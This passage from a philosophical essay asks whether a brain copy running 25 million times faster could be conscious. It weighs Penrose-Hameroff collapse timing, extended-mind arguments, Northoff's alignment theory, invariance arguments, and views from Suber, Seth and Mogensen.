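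Hameroff and two colleagues replied in 2002 that Tegmark had assumed a much wider separation between the two states than the theory does. They calculated that superpositions would last 10 to 100 microseconds, and described ways in which cells might protect them for longer. Without that protection, even 100 microseconds is 250 times shorter than the theory requires.

Penrose and Hameroff changed their theory in 2014, after Anirban Bandyopadhyay's laboratory had reported that microtubules resonate at much higher frequencies, including in the megahertz range. In a passage that Hunt and Schooler quote, Penrose and Hameroff concede that 10 to several hundred milliseconds is a long time for a quantum system to stay isolated. They suggest that the familiar brain rhythms are instead beats, the slow pattern that arises when two oscillations with slightly different frequencies drift in and out of step.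 For example, oscillations at 10,000,000 and 10,000,040 Hz produce a beat at 40 Hz.

Beats make isolation easier. A superposition that lasts 100 nanoseconds, about one cycle at 10 MHz, is well within the 10 microseconds that Hameroff's group calculated, although it is still a million times longer than Tegmark's figure. But under Penrose's equation, a collapse after 100 nanoseconds needs 250,000 times as much E as one after 25 milliseconds. By the 1996 estimate, about 5 million billion tubulin molecules would have to take part, and larger superpositions are generally harder to protect. The change also weakens the link with 40 Hz, which now comes from a small difference between two much faster rhythms rather than from the length of a conscious moment.

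Two experiments from 2024 are relevant to parts of the theory. Michael Wiest's group found that rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness under the anaesthetic isoflurane when they were first given epothilone B, a drug that stabilizes microtubules. This suggests that anaesthetics act partly through microtubules, but the drug could delay unconsciousness without any quantum process. Nathan Babcock and colleagues reported signs that networks of the amino acid tryptophan in microtubules emit light collectively, a quantum effect, at room temperature. This finding makes quantum effects in warm proteins more plausible, but it is unrelated to gravity or to the displaced mass that determines E.

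The gravitational part of the theory has less experimental support. Lajos Diósi proposed a closely related form of collapse that should make matter emit faint radiation. In 2021, physicists at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy reported finding too little of this radiation, which rules out the simplest version of his model. Penrose's own proposal does not predict the radiation, so this result does not rule it out. But no experiment has yet shown a superposition collapsing after the time ħ/E, in a brain or anywhere else.

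## Speed relative to the body and the surroundings

In Penrose's theory, a physical constant makes a system's absolute speed matter. On the relative-speed view, running the copy of a brain 25 million times faster causes a problem only when the copy is connected to an ordinary body in an ordinary room.

The mismatch could prevent the copy from behaving intelligently, because its decisions would come at the wrong time. It could also prevent the copy from perceiving this world, because events would reach it too slowly to form movements or sounds. Or it could leave the copy with no experience at all. Evidence that speed matters for behaviour or perception doesn't show that it matters for consciousness. A completely paralysed person can't act, and a person in a dark, silent room perceives very little, but both can be conscious.

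### Dennett on speed and intelligence

Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, argued that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence. He was replying to John Searle, who held that running the right program could never by itself give a machine a mind. Dennett thought it could, if the program ran fast enough. He argued that an animal or machine that can't work out what is changing around it in time to fend for itself is not intelligent in practice, however complex it is. By the same reasoning, it would make sense for brain rhythms to stay matched to the speed of muscle.

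Dennett meant speed relative to the events that matter to an intelligence, and he denied that speed above some critical level has a mysterious effect of its own. If those events unfolded a hundred times more slowly, an intelligence could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing, but in our universe the slowed intelligence would be hopeless. He also imagined two machines running the same program, one of them a million times slower because it is made of beer cans tied together with string. Both compute the same function, but only the fast one can guide a body through the real world, so he wrote that we might call the fast one a mind but not the slow one.

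This is a convincing argument about behaviour, but it extends to consciousness only if having a mind consists in having the right powers of control. Searle rejected this because he thought a robot could behave perfectly and experience nothing. Dennett recognized that consciousness was the real subject of their dispute but left it for other work. He asked whether some people with Parkinson's disease are demented or just terribly slowed down, and remarked that the slowing would be crippling either way. Nobody would conclude from the slowing alone that these people are unconscious, so the step from behaviour to consciousness needs an argument.

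Dennett's argument also sets only a minimum speed. He worried that electronics would be too slow, citing an estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, 100,000 times more than the parallel computers of the time. He was even prepared to bet that anything as quick-witted as the robot C3PO in *Star Wars* would turn out to have an organic brain. The fast copy would instead be too fast, but it could wait, so his argument doesn't count against gigahertz oscillators.

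### A camera at 30 frames a second

A faithful copy of a brain, sped up so that its 40 Hz rhythm ran at 1 GHz, would have to wait a long time for input relative to its own activity. An ordinary video camera delivers 30 frames a second, so each frame lasts 33.3 milliseconds. That is 1.3 cycles at 40 Hz but 33 million cycles at 1 GHz. Relative to the copy's activity, one frame would last as long as 9.6 days does for a person.

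If a ball rolls past the camera at 1 metre per second, the copy receives a still picture for 9.6 days of its own time, then another in which the ball is 3.3 centimetres further on. It could not see the ball move, though it might infer the movement, as astronomers do from photographs taken months apart. The still picture might also fade from view. An image fixed on a person's retina fades within seconds, so in the copy it would fade within a few hundred nanoseconds of real time unless simulated eyes kept moving across it. A musical note at 440 Hz would reach the copy as a change in air pressure that took nearly 16 hours of its own time to rise and fall once.

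A faster camera would not solve the problem, because the world changes too slowly and supplies too little light. To provide a new frame every 1.3 cycles, the camera would have to take 750 million frames a second. At that rate, a pixel that collects 10,000 photons in an ordinary frame would collect one photon about every 2,500 frames, and the ball would move just over a nanometre between frames.

Playing a recording 25 million times faster can restore the ratio. An hour of video then takes 144 microseconds, and each frame again lasts 1.3 cycles. But the copy cannot influence what it sees, because the events are already over. To let it interact with live events, an engineer could run the copy for 1.3 nanoseconds on each new frame and pause it until the next one arrives. It would then keep pace with the room and could control a robot, although it would be running for only one 25-millionth of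 the time.

If a simulated world runs as fast as the copy, the copy can interact with it live, without pauses. Schreiber and colleagues did this on a smaller scale by giving agents on a BrainScaleS-2 chip a faster environment. The hardware simulating the copy's world would have to be close to the copy, because a signal travelling at half the speed of light covers only 20 centimetres during one frame.

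None of these remedies changes the copy's circuits. A person who had to look at one photograph for 9.6 days would still be conscious. The example therefore supports the claim that speed matters for perceiving this world, but it doesn't show whether the copy experiences anything between frames.

### Clark's argument from fast timing

Speed relative to the surroundings would matter more if the body and the world were part of the physical basis of experience. The philosopher Alva Noë has suggested that rolling wine across the tongue may be the only way to produce exactly that taste. The tongue and the wine would then be part of the experience's physical basis, and a brain that ran much faster than they do would be out of sync with the rest of it.

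Clark (2009), in *Spreading the Joy?*, rejects this idea, although he has no general objection to minds that extend beyond the head. In 1998 he and David Chalmers had argued that a notebook can form part of a person's memory if they rely on it as others rely on their brains. He thinks consciousness is different, for the following reasons:

1. Conscious experience may require groups of neurons to synchronize to within milliseconds. Synchrony might bind information together, or it might accompany attention, which lets information into working memory.
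2. The body has mass, so it passes slow signals and blocks fast ones, much as a wall lets through the bass of a neighbour's music but not the treble.
3. Operations that need millisecond timing can therefore take place only in the brain and the rest of the central nervous system.
4. The body and the world drive these operations from outside, but they are not part of them.

Clark concludes that the machinery of consciousness is probably all in the head. He offers the premise about synchrony as a supposition, citing Singer among others, and the mixed evidence on gamma since then has not strengthened it much. The premise about the body comes from the philosopher and neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith, and it applies better to muscles than to the senses. People locate sounds partly by differences of tens of microseconds in when a sound reaches each ear, so hearing, at least, preserves timing differences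 much smaller than a millisecond.

If Clark is right, the surroundings matter to consciousness only as a cause, and anything else that drove the neurons in the same way would have the same effect. His argument depends on the gap in speed between fast processes inside the head and slow ones outside, not on the millisecond timescale itself. If the fast copy has an ordinary body, this gap is 25 million times wider, which strengthens the case for locating its consciousness entirely inside the copy.

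### Vold's reply and a faster link

Vold (2015), in *The Parity Argument for Extended Consciousness*, considers several readings of Clark's claim about speed and rejects them all. Computers can already process information faster than brains, so speed is not special to neurons. The link to the outside world can't be too slow, because what we see changes in roughly real time. She asks why a link fast enough to change an experience isn't fast enough to help constitute one. The parts of a system can also run at different speeds, as those of a wristwatch do, as long as each plays its role at the right time. Unconscious skills such as driving may need fast processing too. If so, Clark's argument would also count against the extended unconscious mind, which he defends.

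The wristwatch is a good example of how slow and fast parts can work together. But Clark could answer that a part that can't synchronize to within a millisecond can't fill a role that requires it. The point about vision is less convincing, since a signal can change what we see within a tenth of a second without being synchronized with neurons to the millisecond.

Vold also imagines the iCog, a device worn on the ear and wired to the brain, whose silicon chips replace a patient's failing neurons. If the chips do everything the neurons did, part of the machinery of the patient's consciousness is now outside the body. Clark had already allowed for such a case, noting that his result holds only for "standard human agents circa 2009" and that a fast brain-machine link might change it. The device could even be in another city, since a signal travelling at half the speed of light covers 150 kilometres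 in a millisecond.

Vold adds that the iCog could itself consist of neurons, which would make speed irrelevant. This isn't quite right, because a link made of neurons can be too slow. At 10 metres per second, a signal would take most of a gamma cycle to cover 20 centimetres. Signals have to reach the other parts of the system in time, wherever those parts are and whatever they are made of. A fast link can therefore enlarge the conscious system, but that is no reason to think the enlarged system must also match the speed of everything beyond it.

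In a later reply, *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*, Chalmers is inclined to agree with Vold. He had suggested that consciousness needs a connection that carries a great deal of information quickly, but he now points out that light carries an enormous amount of information to the eye. He proposes instead that information must be directly available for controlling thought and action. Information in a notebook isn't directly available, because it first has to travel from the page to the eye and then to the visual cortex. An external circuit wired into the brain can meet this condition, as can the circuits of the fast copy. Chalmers doesn't regard the argument as decisive, but his condition concerns the route information takes, not its speed.

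### Alignment with the timescales of the world

Georg Northoff's temporo-spatial theory of consciousness gives more weight to the relation between brain and surroundings. *How do the brain's time and space mediate consciousness* proposed the theory in 2017, and its mechanisms include "nestedness" and "alignment". Nestedness means that fast, weak fluctuations in brain activity occur within slower, stronger ones. Alignment means that brain activity adapts to the timing of stimuli from the body and the world. Nestedness is meant to explain the level of consciousness, and alignment its contents.

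According to *As without, so within* (2023), alignment has three layers. The slowest timescales provide a background that different people share. At intermediate timescales, the brain's activity matches the statistics of its input, and at the fastest, brain rhythms shift their phase to follow the onset of individual stimuli.

A uniform speed-up affects nestedness and alignment differently. In a nested system, power P falls as frequency f rises, roughly as

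P = 1/f^β

where β, the power-law exponent, measures how steeply it falls. If every process runs a times faster, each frequency f in the copy corresponds to f/a in the original, and the formula becomes

P = 1/(f/a)^β = a^β/f^β

up to a constant factor. The exponent is still β, so the copy is as nested as the brain. Alignment compares the system with something outside it, so it is lost unless the outside speeds up too.

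Klar, Çatal and colleagues (2023), in *Scale-free dynamics in the core-periphery topography and task alignment decline*, looked for both mechanisms in patients who were about to have small pituitary tumours removed. Of 20 patients, 13 kept still enough for the analysis. The researchers used functional MRI, which tracks slow changes in blood oxygen, to scan them in three states: awake, sedated with propofol and fully anaesthetised. In each state, the patients rested and then heard 60 recordings of either their own name or a stranger's. The names came every 15.5 to 25.5 seconds, or at 0.039 to 0.064 Hz. The researchers measured the exponent between 0.01 and 0.1 Hz, and expected it to rise as the brain shifted power towards the slow rhythm of the names.

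| State | Association areas, rest | Association areas, names | Mainly sensory and motor areas, rest | Mainly sensory and motor areas, names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awake | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Sedated | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Anaesthetised | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.08 | −0.08 |

Under anaesthesia the exponent fell to about zero, meaning that slow and fast fluctuations were equally strong. The names caused a statistically significant rise in the exponent only when the patients were awake (p = 0.038 for association areas and 0.019 for the others). Klar and colleagues take this as evidence for both nestedness and alignment.

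The evidence for alignment is thin. In association areas, the average rise was larger under sedation (0.10) than in wakefulness (0.07), and the rise under sedation missed significance only because it varied more between patients. A steeper spectrum also doesn't prove that the brain was following the names. *Scale‐free dynamics of core‐periphery topography*, an earlier study by the same group, raises the possibility that attention or mind-wandering produces such a rise. As Klar and colleagues acknowledge, several EEG studies found that the exponent rose rather than fell under anaesthesia.

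The experiment is even less informative about relative speed, because it varied the drug but not the pace of surrounding events. A brain that hardly responds to sounds will not align with them, whether or not consciousness requires alignment. A better test would change the pace of events while people stayed awake and check whether their experience faded. Everyday life suggests it wouldn't, since people remain conscious when they turn from a fast tennis match to a slow sunset.

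*An Unavoidable Mind-Set Reversal* raises a more basic objection to the theory, arguing that Northoff equates the physical time of brain activity with time as people experience it, although the two differ in kind. If they do differ in kind, a match between the timescales of brain and world could not by itself explain experience.

Alignment can also be between processes within the system. Kraikivski (2019), in *Systems of Oscillators Designed for a Specific Conscious Percept*, describes networks in which each oscillating process gets its meaning from its relations to all the others. He suggests that complex percepts might require temporo-spatial alignment among these processes. The fast copy keeps this kind of alignment because it is part of the system's internal pattern.

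### Dreaming without the world

Dreams are a natural test of whether consciousness needs ongoing contact with the surroundings. During REM sleep, when dreams are most vivid, the brain responds little to the senses and paralyses most of the muscles. Yet people woken from REM sleep often report having seen, heard and done things. If they were conscious at the time, consciousness doesn't require the brain to keep pace with events around it.

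Clark warns against concluding too much from dreams. He points out that some experiences occur without the auditory cortex, but this doesn't show that no experience depends on it. Similarly, dreams don't show that waking perception could occur without the world. But the claim that consciousness as such requires a matching speed covers every experience, so dreams count against it. They are also better evidence than the imaginary brain in a vat, because no machine replaces the body and the world in a dream. The vat does replace them, by supplying simulated input, so as Clark notes, it can't show that what they do is unnecessary.

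A defender of the relative-speed view could point out that a sleeping brain still receives signals from the body, and that alignment in Northoff's theory includes the body. If the copy were connected to an ordinary heart beating once a second, the beats would be about 290 days apart in its own time. But people with certain mechanical heart pumps have almost no pulse and are still conscious, so a regular heartbeat, at least, doesn't seem essential.

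Another possible reply is that dreamers learned to see and hear while awake, in a world that moved at a suitable speed. A network that had never interacted with such a world might have nothing to dream about. Relative speed would then matter for how a mind develops, but a faithful copy of an adult brain's connections would include the results of that development.

If the copy reproduced a sleeping brain, a 20-minute dream would take 48 microseconds, and a camera in the room would almost certainly deliver no new frame during it. The sleeping person would also take in little of the room. So anyone who accepts that the person is conscious while dreaming needs a reason other than lost contact with the surroundings to deny that the copy is conscious.

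## Whether speeding up or slowing down everything would change consciousness

Someone who thinks that the dreaming person is conscious and the copy isn't could say that the copy simply runs too fast. The usual reply applies to any change of speed, in either direction:

1. If every process in a system speeds up or slows down by the same factor, each event keeps its causes and effects, and all durations keep the same ratios to one another.
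2. Whether a system is conscious, and what it experiences, depends only on these causal relations and ratios.
3. So the change of speed makes no difference to the system's consciousness.

This is the invariance argument. Premise 1 follows from the mathematics of rescaling, at least for a network whose rates and delays all change by the same factor. Premise 2 is a slightly broader version of the relational view, so the argument is only as strong as the case for that view.

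### The case for the relational premise

Not everyone who accepts the relational premise thinks that ordinary computers can be conscious. Blum and Blum think they can, and allow a tick of their machine to last any length of time. Integrated information theory and the macrostate theory of Moyal and colleagues also imply that an exact sped-up copy would have the same experiences, but both rule out consciousness in ordinary computers. Penrose and Hameroff reject the premise because their law contains a physical constant. Pockett has to reject it if her range of 1 to 100 Hz is a law of nature.

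One argument for the premise uses a thought experiment in which a brain and a simulated world gradually speed up together. At every speed the person says the same things in the same order, including "nothing has changed" when somebody in that world asks. If experience had faded along the way, the person would still sincerely describe colours and pains that no longer existed, which is hard to believe.

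David Chalmers has used similar reasoning about replacing neurons with silicon parts. The philosopher Ned Block objects that this reasoning begs the question, as Seth reports in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). If consciousness depends on the material, the replacement would change it, and the person might not notice, because experience can change without the person experiencing the change. The objection applies equally to speed. A rescaled brain produces the same reports whether or not its consciousness survives, so we can't use the reports to determine whether it has.

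A better argument is based on how frequency affects a brain. Any part of the brain that responds to a rhythm, such as a membrane that takes time to charge, has its own timescale, and its response depends on the ratio between that timescale and the rhythm's. Speeding up everything equally would preserve these ratios, so the brain would do, say and believe the same things. If consciousness depended on absolute frequency instead, the fast copy would believe that it was conscious for exactly the reasons we do, and be wrong. That isn't impossible, and Pockett already holds that conscious fields have no effect on behaviour. But we would then have no good explanation of why our own beliefs about being conscious are right.

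*The Subject in Subjective Time*, a thesis on duration and wellbeing, argues that if a brain slows down, its experience must slow down too. It uses the example of a spell that slows every process in someone's brain while you talk to them. If their experience kept its old pace, it would run ahead of the brain processes that normally go with it, and they would experience parts of the conversation before those parts took place. This argument is convincing if the slowed person experiences anything, but it doesn't rule out that experience fades out altogether.

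The thesis also considers the reply that some process essential to experience can't change speed. It argues that the most likely physical limits, such as the speed of light, restrict how far a mind can speed up but not how far it can slow down. This argument doesn't refute the reply for the fast copy.

### Suber's slowed brain

In *Mind and Baud Rate*, the philosopher Peter Suber (1989) asks whether a system could have everything a mind needs except speed. He uses "baud rate" to mean the speed at which the parts of a system exchange information. He imagines reproducing a brain's exchanges by carrying pennies or marbles between pails, which could be light years apart. In case the pails leave out something essential, he also imagines a knob that slows the electricity and chemistry of an ordinary brain and changes nothing else.

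If a system can be too slow to be conscious, slowing it down might end its consciousness at a definite point or reduce it gradually. Suber asks whether a critical rate would be a new constant of nature or would depend on something in the system, such as the distance between its parts. A supporter of the absolute-frequency view has to say it is a constant, because a threshold that depended on the system's dimensions could differ from one machine to another.

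Suber then contrasts two emergent properties, which belong to a whole but not to its separate parts. A slow processor can run the same software as a fast one and do the same work, but a balloon shrinks if cooling slows the air molecules inside it. Turning the knob could therefore destroy consciousness if consciousness resembles the balloon, but would be harmless if it resembles the work that software does.

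The balloon is less of a contrast than it seems, because cooling slows only the air inside. Molecules moving at half speed hit the rubber half as often and half as hard, so their pressure falls to a quarter. If the air outside and the rubber slowed by the same factor, the outside pressure and the pull of the rubber would also fall to a quarter, and the balloon would keep its size. A pressure gauge that had not slowed down would still show the drop. To show that slowness alone could prevent a mind, someone would have to explain why consciousness is like the balloon's pressure in pascals rather than its size, which depends only on ratios.

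Software is also an imperfect model, because it tolerates uneven delays between its steps, whereas a network of oscillators can lose synchrony if only one set of delays changes. The relational view therefore requires events to have the right relative timing as well as the right order.

Suber's own argument that speed doesn't matter starts from the fact that signals take time to pass between neurons, yet we notice no jerks in our experience. He suggests that we wouldn't notice longer gaps between signals either, because a mind made of these exchanges could no more notice the gaps between them than a fingertip could feel the space inside its own atoms. In a note added in 2000, he concludes that a slowed mind would be "just as sharp, only slower". But the argument shows only that a slow mind would not notice its slowness. A person whose experience ended when the knob was turned down would notice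 no gaps either, so not noticing gaps doesn't show that experience continues.

If there is no minimum speed, slowness doesn't rule out minds in anthills, swamps and the postal service. Suber accepts this, but points out that a mind also needs the right pattern of exchanges, which must be extraordinarily rare. He also wonders about systems running at zero speed, such as an intelligent program on a disk in a drawer. The invariance argument doesn't extend to that case, because a system slowed by any finite factor eventually goes through all its states, while a program stored on a disk never changes state.

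### The luminous room

Suber suspected that slowness accounts for much of the appeal of John Searle's Chinese room argument. Searle imagines a person who knows no Chinese in a room, following written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. The answers are so good that people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker. Since nobody in the room understands Chinese, Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Such a room would be extremely slow, but he insisted that speed was irrelevant.

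The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland replied with a parody in *Could a Machine Think?* (1990). James Clerk Maxwell proposed in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A sceptic of the time could have pumped a magnet up and down in a dark room. By Maxwell's theory this produces electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark, so the sceptic concludes that such waves can't be light.

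The sceptic's argument in the parody fails because the magnet moves about 10¹⁵ times too slowly to make visible light. Pumped once a second, it makes waves 300,000 kilometres long, while those of visible light are 400 to 700 nanometres long. The sceptic dismisses frequency as irrelevant because, by Maxwell's own account, the room already contains everything essential to light. Maxwell could correctly answer that the room is full of light too weak and too long in wavelength for human eyes, but people in the 1860s would have laughed at him.

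Churchland and Churchland wanted to show that we can't learn anything about minds from a room that seems not to understand, just as we can't learn anything about the nature of light from a room that looks dark. They agreed with Searle that his room doesn't understand Chinese, but thought his argument assumed what it set out to prove. Their example raises the question of whether consciousness has a minimum frequency, though they didn't claim that it does. The answer depends on what one means by light.

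The absolute-frequency view could be right if consciousness is like visible light, which occupies a band of roughly 400 to 750 trillion hertz. A wave outside that band isn't visible light, however similar it is otherwise. Electromagnetic radiation in general isn't limited to a band, and radio waves, visible light and X-rays all obey the same equations and differ only in frequency. If consciousness is like radiation in general, a gigahertz copy of a brain could be as conscious as the original.

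Which frequencies of light count as visible depends on the pigments in human eyes, and bees can see ultraviolet light that we can't. Consciousness doesn't depend on an outside observer in this way, because a person in pain feels it whether or not anyone else can detect it. Everything inside the copy that responds to its rhythms has sped up with them. In this respect, consciousness seems closer to radiation in general, which isn't limited to one band of frequencies, than to visible light.

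But the frequency of light also matters in ways that have nothing to do with eyes. Light comes in packets called photons, and the energy of each is

E = hf

where f is the frequency and h is Planck's constant. A photon of ultraviolet light can break a chemical bond, and a photon of a radio wave can't. Because h is fixed, the frequency itself determines what a photon can do. The absolute-frequency view would need a constant that does the same for consciousness. Objective reduction contains one, but it applies to superpositions and not to electrical rhythms. Synchrony theories offer nothing comparable that would pick out 30 to 100 Hz.

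The parody also doesn't slow everything down uniformly, because the magnet's waves still travel at the speed of light. That is why they are so much longer than the room.

### A traveller at 99% of the speed of light

Special relativity seems to provide a quick refutation of the absolute-frequency view. According to Einstein's theory, a moving clock runs slow by the factor

γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

where v is its speed and c is the speed of light. At 99% of the speed of light, γ is about 7.1. A space traveller whose brain has a 40 Hz rhythm on the ship's clock has one of about 5.6 Hz as measured from Earth, which is in the theta band. A window of 100 milliseconds becomes one of 709. Signals from the ship would arrive at yet another rate, because each has a different distance to cover. They would reach Earth at 2.8 Hz while the ship was moving away and at 564 Hz while it was approaching.

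The traveller, in turn, measures the rhythms of people on Earth at 5.6 Hz, and both measurements are correct. If consciousness required 30 to 100 Hz as measured by whoever is observing, the traveller would be conscious by the ship's clock and unconscious by Earth's. Seth assumes, as most people do, that there is a fact about whether something is conscious, and such a fact can't depend on who is observing.

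However, a supporter of the absolute-frequency view can avoid this by measuring frequency with a clock that travels with the system. Such a clock measures proper time, and all observers agree on how much proper time passes between two events in the traveller's brain. Mogensen's working paper *Welfare and felt duration* considers a parallel worry, that relativity leaves pains with no objective duration. *The Subject in Subjective Time* credits him with the answer that a pain's duration is the proper time that passes for the sufferer. The frequency of a brain rhythm can likewise be measured in the brain's proper time.

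The traveller's brain has therefore not sped up or slowed down in the sense that matters here, but the fast copy has sped up. Physicists define the second as 9,192,631,770 cycles of a particular radiation from caesium atoms, and we can see the difference by counting how many of these cycles fit into one cycle of a brain rhythm.

| System | Frequency by its own clock | Frequency measured from Earth | Caesium cycles per cycle of the rhythm |
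|---|---|---|---|
| Person on Earth | 40 Hz | 40 Hz | 230 million |
| Traveller at 99% of light speed | 40 Hz | 5.6 Hz | 230 million |
| Fast copy on Earth | 1 GHz | 1 GHz | 9.2 |

A frequency in hertz is also a ratio, between the system's rate of oscillation and that of the atoms in a clock. On the absolute-frequency view, this ratio matters to consciousness. If everything sped up, including atoms and clocks, no measurement could reveal it, and it isn't clear that anything would have changed. The invariance argument is about systems that change speed while their atoms don't, and relativity has no bearing on whether such a change affects consciousness.

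### Seth on algorithms and living time

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who thinks that consciousness probably requires life, raises a different objection to ignoring physical time. His essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* points out that only the order of steps matters in an algorithm, so the computation would be the same with "a microsecond or a million years" between two steps. A living system can't pause like that because it has to work continuously against the decay that the second law of thermodynamics would otherwise bring about. The activity of neurons is therefore tied to continuous physical time. Seth adds that experience flows rather than jumping from one state to the next.

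This is a serious objection to anyone who thinks that consciousness depends only on the order of steps, but the relational view isn't committed to that. Seth's article lists "fine-grained timing relations" among the things that an algorithm leaves out, and classes Crick and Koch's account of gamma synchrony as a theory about dynamics, not computation. A uniform speed-up preserves the ratios between all those timings. It also keeps a continuous process continuous, so an analog copy would change as smoothly as the original.

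Decay could limit how far a cell can slow down, because the cell has to repair damage at least as fast as it builds up. But this limit also depends on relative speed. A cell can survive if damage and repair slow down together, as frozen embryos do, but it dies if only repair slows down. The fast copy consists of circuits that don't repair themselves at any speed. If Seth is right that consciousness requires life, the copy isn't conscious, whatever its speed. Seth concedes that he has no conclusive argument for this claim.

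In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, Kleiner questions whether timing sets living things apart, noting that some neuromorphic hardware already uses continuous dynamics and fine-grained timing. His example is the first generation of BrainScaleS, which runs 10,000 times faster than biology. A theory that based consciousness on these properties would have to allow that suitably designed machines could be conscious.

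Kleiner therefore suggests a stricter definition, under which biological naturalism is true if no formal description captures what all conscious organisms have in common. Biological naturalism in this sense would directly contradict the relational premise, because causal relations and ratios of durations can be described formally. But it would rule out consciousness in a 40 Hz machine as firmly as in a gigahertz one.

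*Computation & Consciousness*, another reply to Seth, traces the dispute to an ambiguity in the mathematical meaning of "computation". Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, show how a broader meaning could include time. Standard models of digital computation count steps and ignore how long each one takes, but in real-time computing, correct timing can be part of the task, as in an airbag controller. Campero and colleagues classify the objection that physical time matters as contradicting the letter, but not the spirit, of computational functionalism, the view that consciousness depends on computational organization. They don't count it as an objection to conscious machines. This is a reasonable way to accommodate time, but it leaves open whether correct timing means taking a certain number of milliseconds or matching something else in the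 system or its surroundings.

*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) rejects computational accounts. It argues that a physical process computes something only under an observer's interpretation, while consciousness depends on the physical reality of certain dynamics. On this view, whether a machine is conscious depends on whether it is the right kind of self-organizing process. This criterion excludes a mere description or simulation of a brain, but it doesn't set a speed for the real process. A physical network whose dynamics were right but ran a thousand times faster might still qualify.

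### Pauses and true changes of speed

A million-year wait between two steps of an algorithm is a pause rather than a uniform slowdown. If a brain runs 1,000 times slower, each cycle of its 40 Hz rhythm takes 25 seconds and a 100-millisecond window takes 100 seconds, so the window still contains four cycles. If the brain instead stops for 1,000 years in the middle of one cycle, that cycle lasts over a trillion times as long as the next. The pause changes the ratios between durations, so the invariance argument doesn't apply.

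Campero and colleagues quote questions from their co-author Derek Shiller. If someone halts a computation halfway through an experience and restarts it 1,000 years later, is the experience drawn out over the whole pause, or is there no experience until the restart? And if each step takes a millennium, does experience come and go?

The effect of a pause may depend on whether the whole system stops or only part of it. If everything stops together and later resumes from the same state, the phase relations are intact, and only an outside clock can show that time has passed. A supporter of the relational view can then say that periods when nothing happens don't count, although that is an extra assumption. If only part of the system stops, the phase relations change. For example, if two groups of neurons were firing together at 40 Hz and one paused for 12.5 milliseconds, they would end up half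 a cycle apart. On the window view, even a complete pause could matter, because the events before and after it might no longer fall within the required duration.

Suber proposes repeatedly turning an intelligent machine off and on, then asking whether it noticed anything unusual. It would probably say no, however long the pauses were. People usually know they have been unconscious because they wake up in a characteristic state, whereas the machine would carry on from where it had stopped. We couldn't tell from its answer whether its experience had stopped, stretched or never existed.

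Slowing down a digital simulation is similar to pausing it between steps. A comment on *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, Mogensen's summary of his own work, explains that lowering a processor's clock speed doesn't slow the signals inside it, but only lengthens the wait before the next step. If a chip's circuits need half a nanosecond for each step, they are idle half of the time at 1 GHz, and at one step per second they are idle for all but half a nanosecond of each second. By contrast, cooling a brain slows the process itself, as does fitting an oscillator circuit with larger capacitors, which Chou and colleagues did. Examples of simulations at different clock speeds are therefore weaker evidence about uniform scaling than they seem.

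Pauses may also affect how one moment of experience connects with the next. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) draws on William James and Edmund Husserl in discussing how an AI might experience time. Both held that each moment of experience includes something of what has just passed and an expectation of what is about to come. A uniform slow-down makes this structure last longer but leaves it intact. A pause also leaves it intact if a stored state is enough to retain the past moment, but not if retaining it requires a process that keeps running.

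### How much experience there is

Suppose the fast copy is conscious and has a headache that feels a minute long but lasts 2.4 microseconds by an ordinary clock. In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), Mogensen asks whether such a pain is as bad as a minute of the same pain in us. Many people assume that it is, because felt duration (how long an experience seems from the inside) is the same for both. The research group Rethink Priorities (2020) took a similar view in comparing animals. Its researcher Jason Schukraft estimated a 70% chance that species differ in their rate of experience in morally relevant ways. Mogensen's estimate is 10 to 30%.

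He mainly argues that felt duration doesn't matter in itself, on the most plausible accounts of what it is. On one account, an event seems longer when a person's thoughts speed up relative to it, but he sees no reason why racing thoughts alone should make a pain worse. On another, experience comes in separate frames, and an event seems longer when it contains more of them. More frames might make a pain worse by filling more clock time with it, but then the clock time would matter rather than the felt duration.

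Mogensen also rejects a popular argument for felt duration, which appeals to simulations that go through the same experiences at different speeds. The simulations are indistinguishable from the inside, but he denies that this makes their pains equally bad. Every instant of a steady one-second pain can be paired with an instant of a steady two-second pain that feels the same, yet the two-second pain is surely worse. *The Subject in Subjective Time* defends felt duration by asking readers to imagine that their whole life so far has been an arcade game lasting a few minutes. Few would agree that the joys and sufferings of that life counted for only a few minutes.

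This dispute is about how much experience there is and how much it matters. It doesn't support the claim that a system can be too fast to be conscious, because Mogensen assumes for the sake of argument that the simulations have the same experiences at every speed.

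## Whether phase locking at any frequency would be enough

If experience is the same at every speed, a network of gigahertz oscillators could be conscious as long as it had the right pattern of phase relations. A relational theory then has to specify which patterns are right and whether phase locking alone is enough.

### Yates and the shape of a water molecule

The philosopher David Yates gives the most explicit relational theory in *Neural Synchrony and the Causal Efficacy of Consciousness* (2018), where he argues that synchronous oscillation is part of what conscious experience is. He wanted to solve a dilemma about how minds cause behaviour. If pain is identical to a certain kind of brain activity, it can cause a scream, but only creatures with brains like ours can feel it. If very different systems can feel pain, the pain itself seems to cause nothing, because each system's underlying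 physical state already causes the scream. Yates looked for a property that systems made of different materials can share and that has effects of its own.

His example is the shape of a water molecule, whose two oxygen-hydrogen bonds meet at about 104.5°. Each bond is slightly negative at the oxygen end, and its dipole moment, μ, measures this imbalance. Because the bonds are not in a straight line, their dipole moments add up to 2μ cos(52.25°), or about 1.22μ. In a straight molecule they would cancel. The combined dipole moment makes water molecules line up in an electric field, which is how microwave ovens heat food. Three plastic balls in a classroom model can have the same shape, although their material and the distances between them are different.

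Yates regards synchrony as a shape in time. He compares the frequencies of the oscillators to the distances between atoms in a molecule, and their phase difference to the angle between the bonds. The comparison extends to speed, since a network that runs 25 million times faster has the same phase differences, just as a model a billion times larger than the molecule has the same bond angle.

However, the plastic model doesn't line up in an electric field as water does, because its balls lack the right charges. Yates accepts that things with the same shape can have different effects, and says that synchrony helps groups of neurons communicate only if they are coupled and their sensitivity varies over the cycle. If two people's brains happened to oscillate in step, that would not help them communicate.

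On his theory, a system represents something consciously if it meets two conditions:

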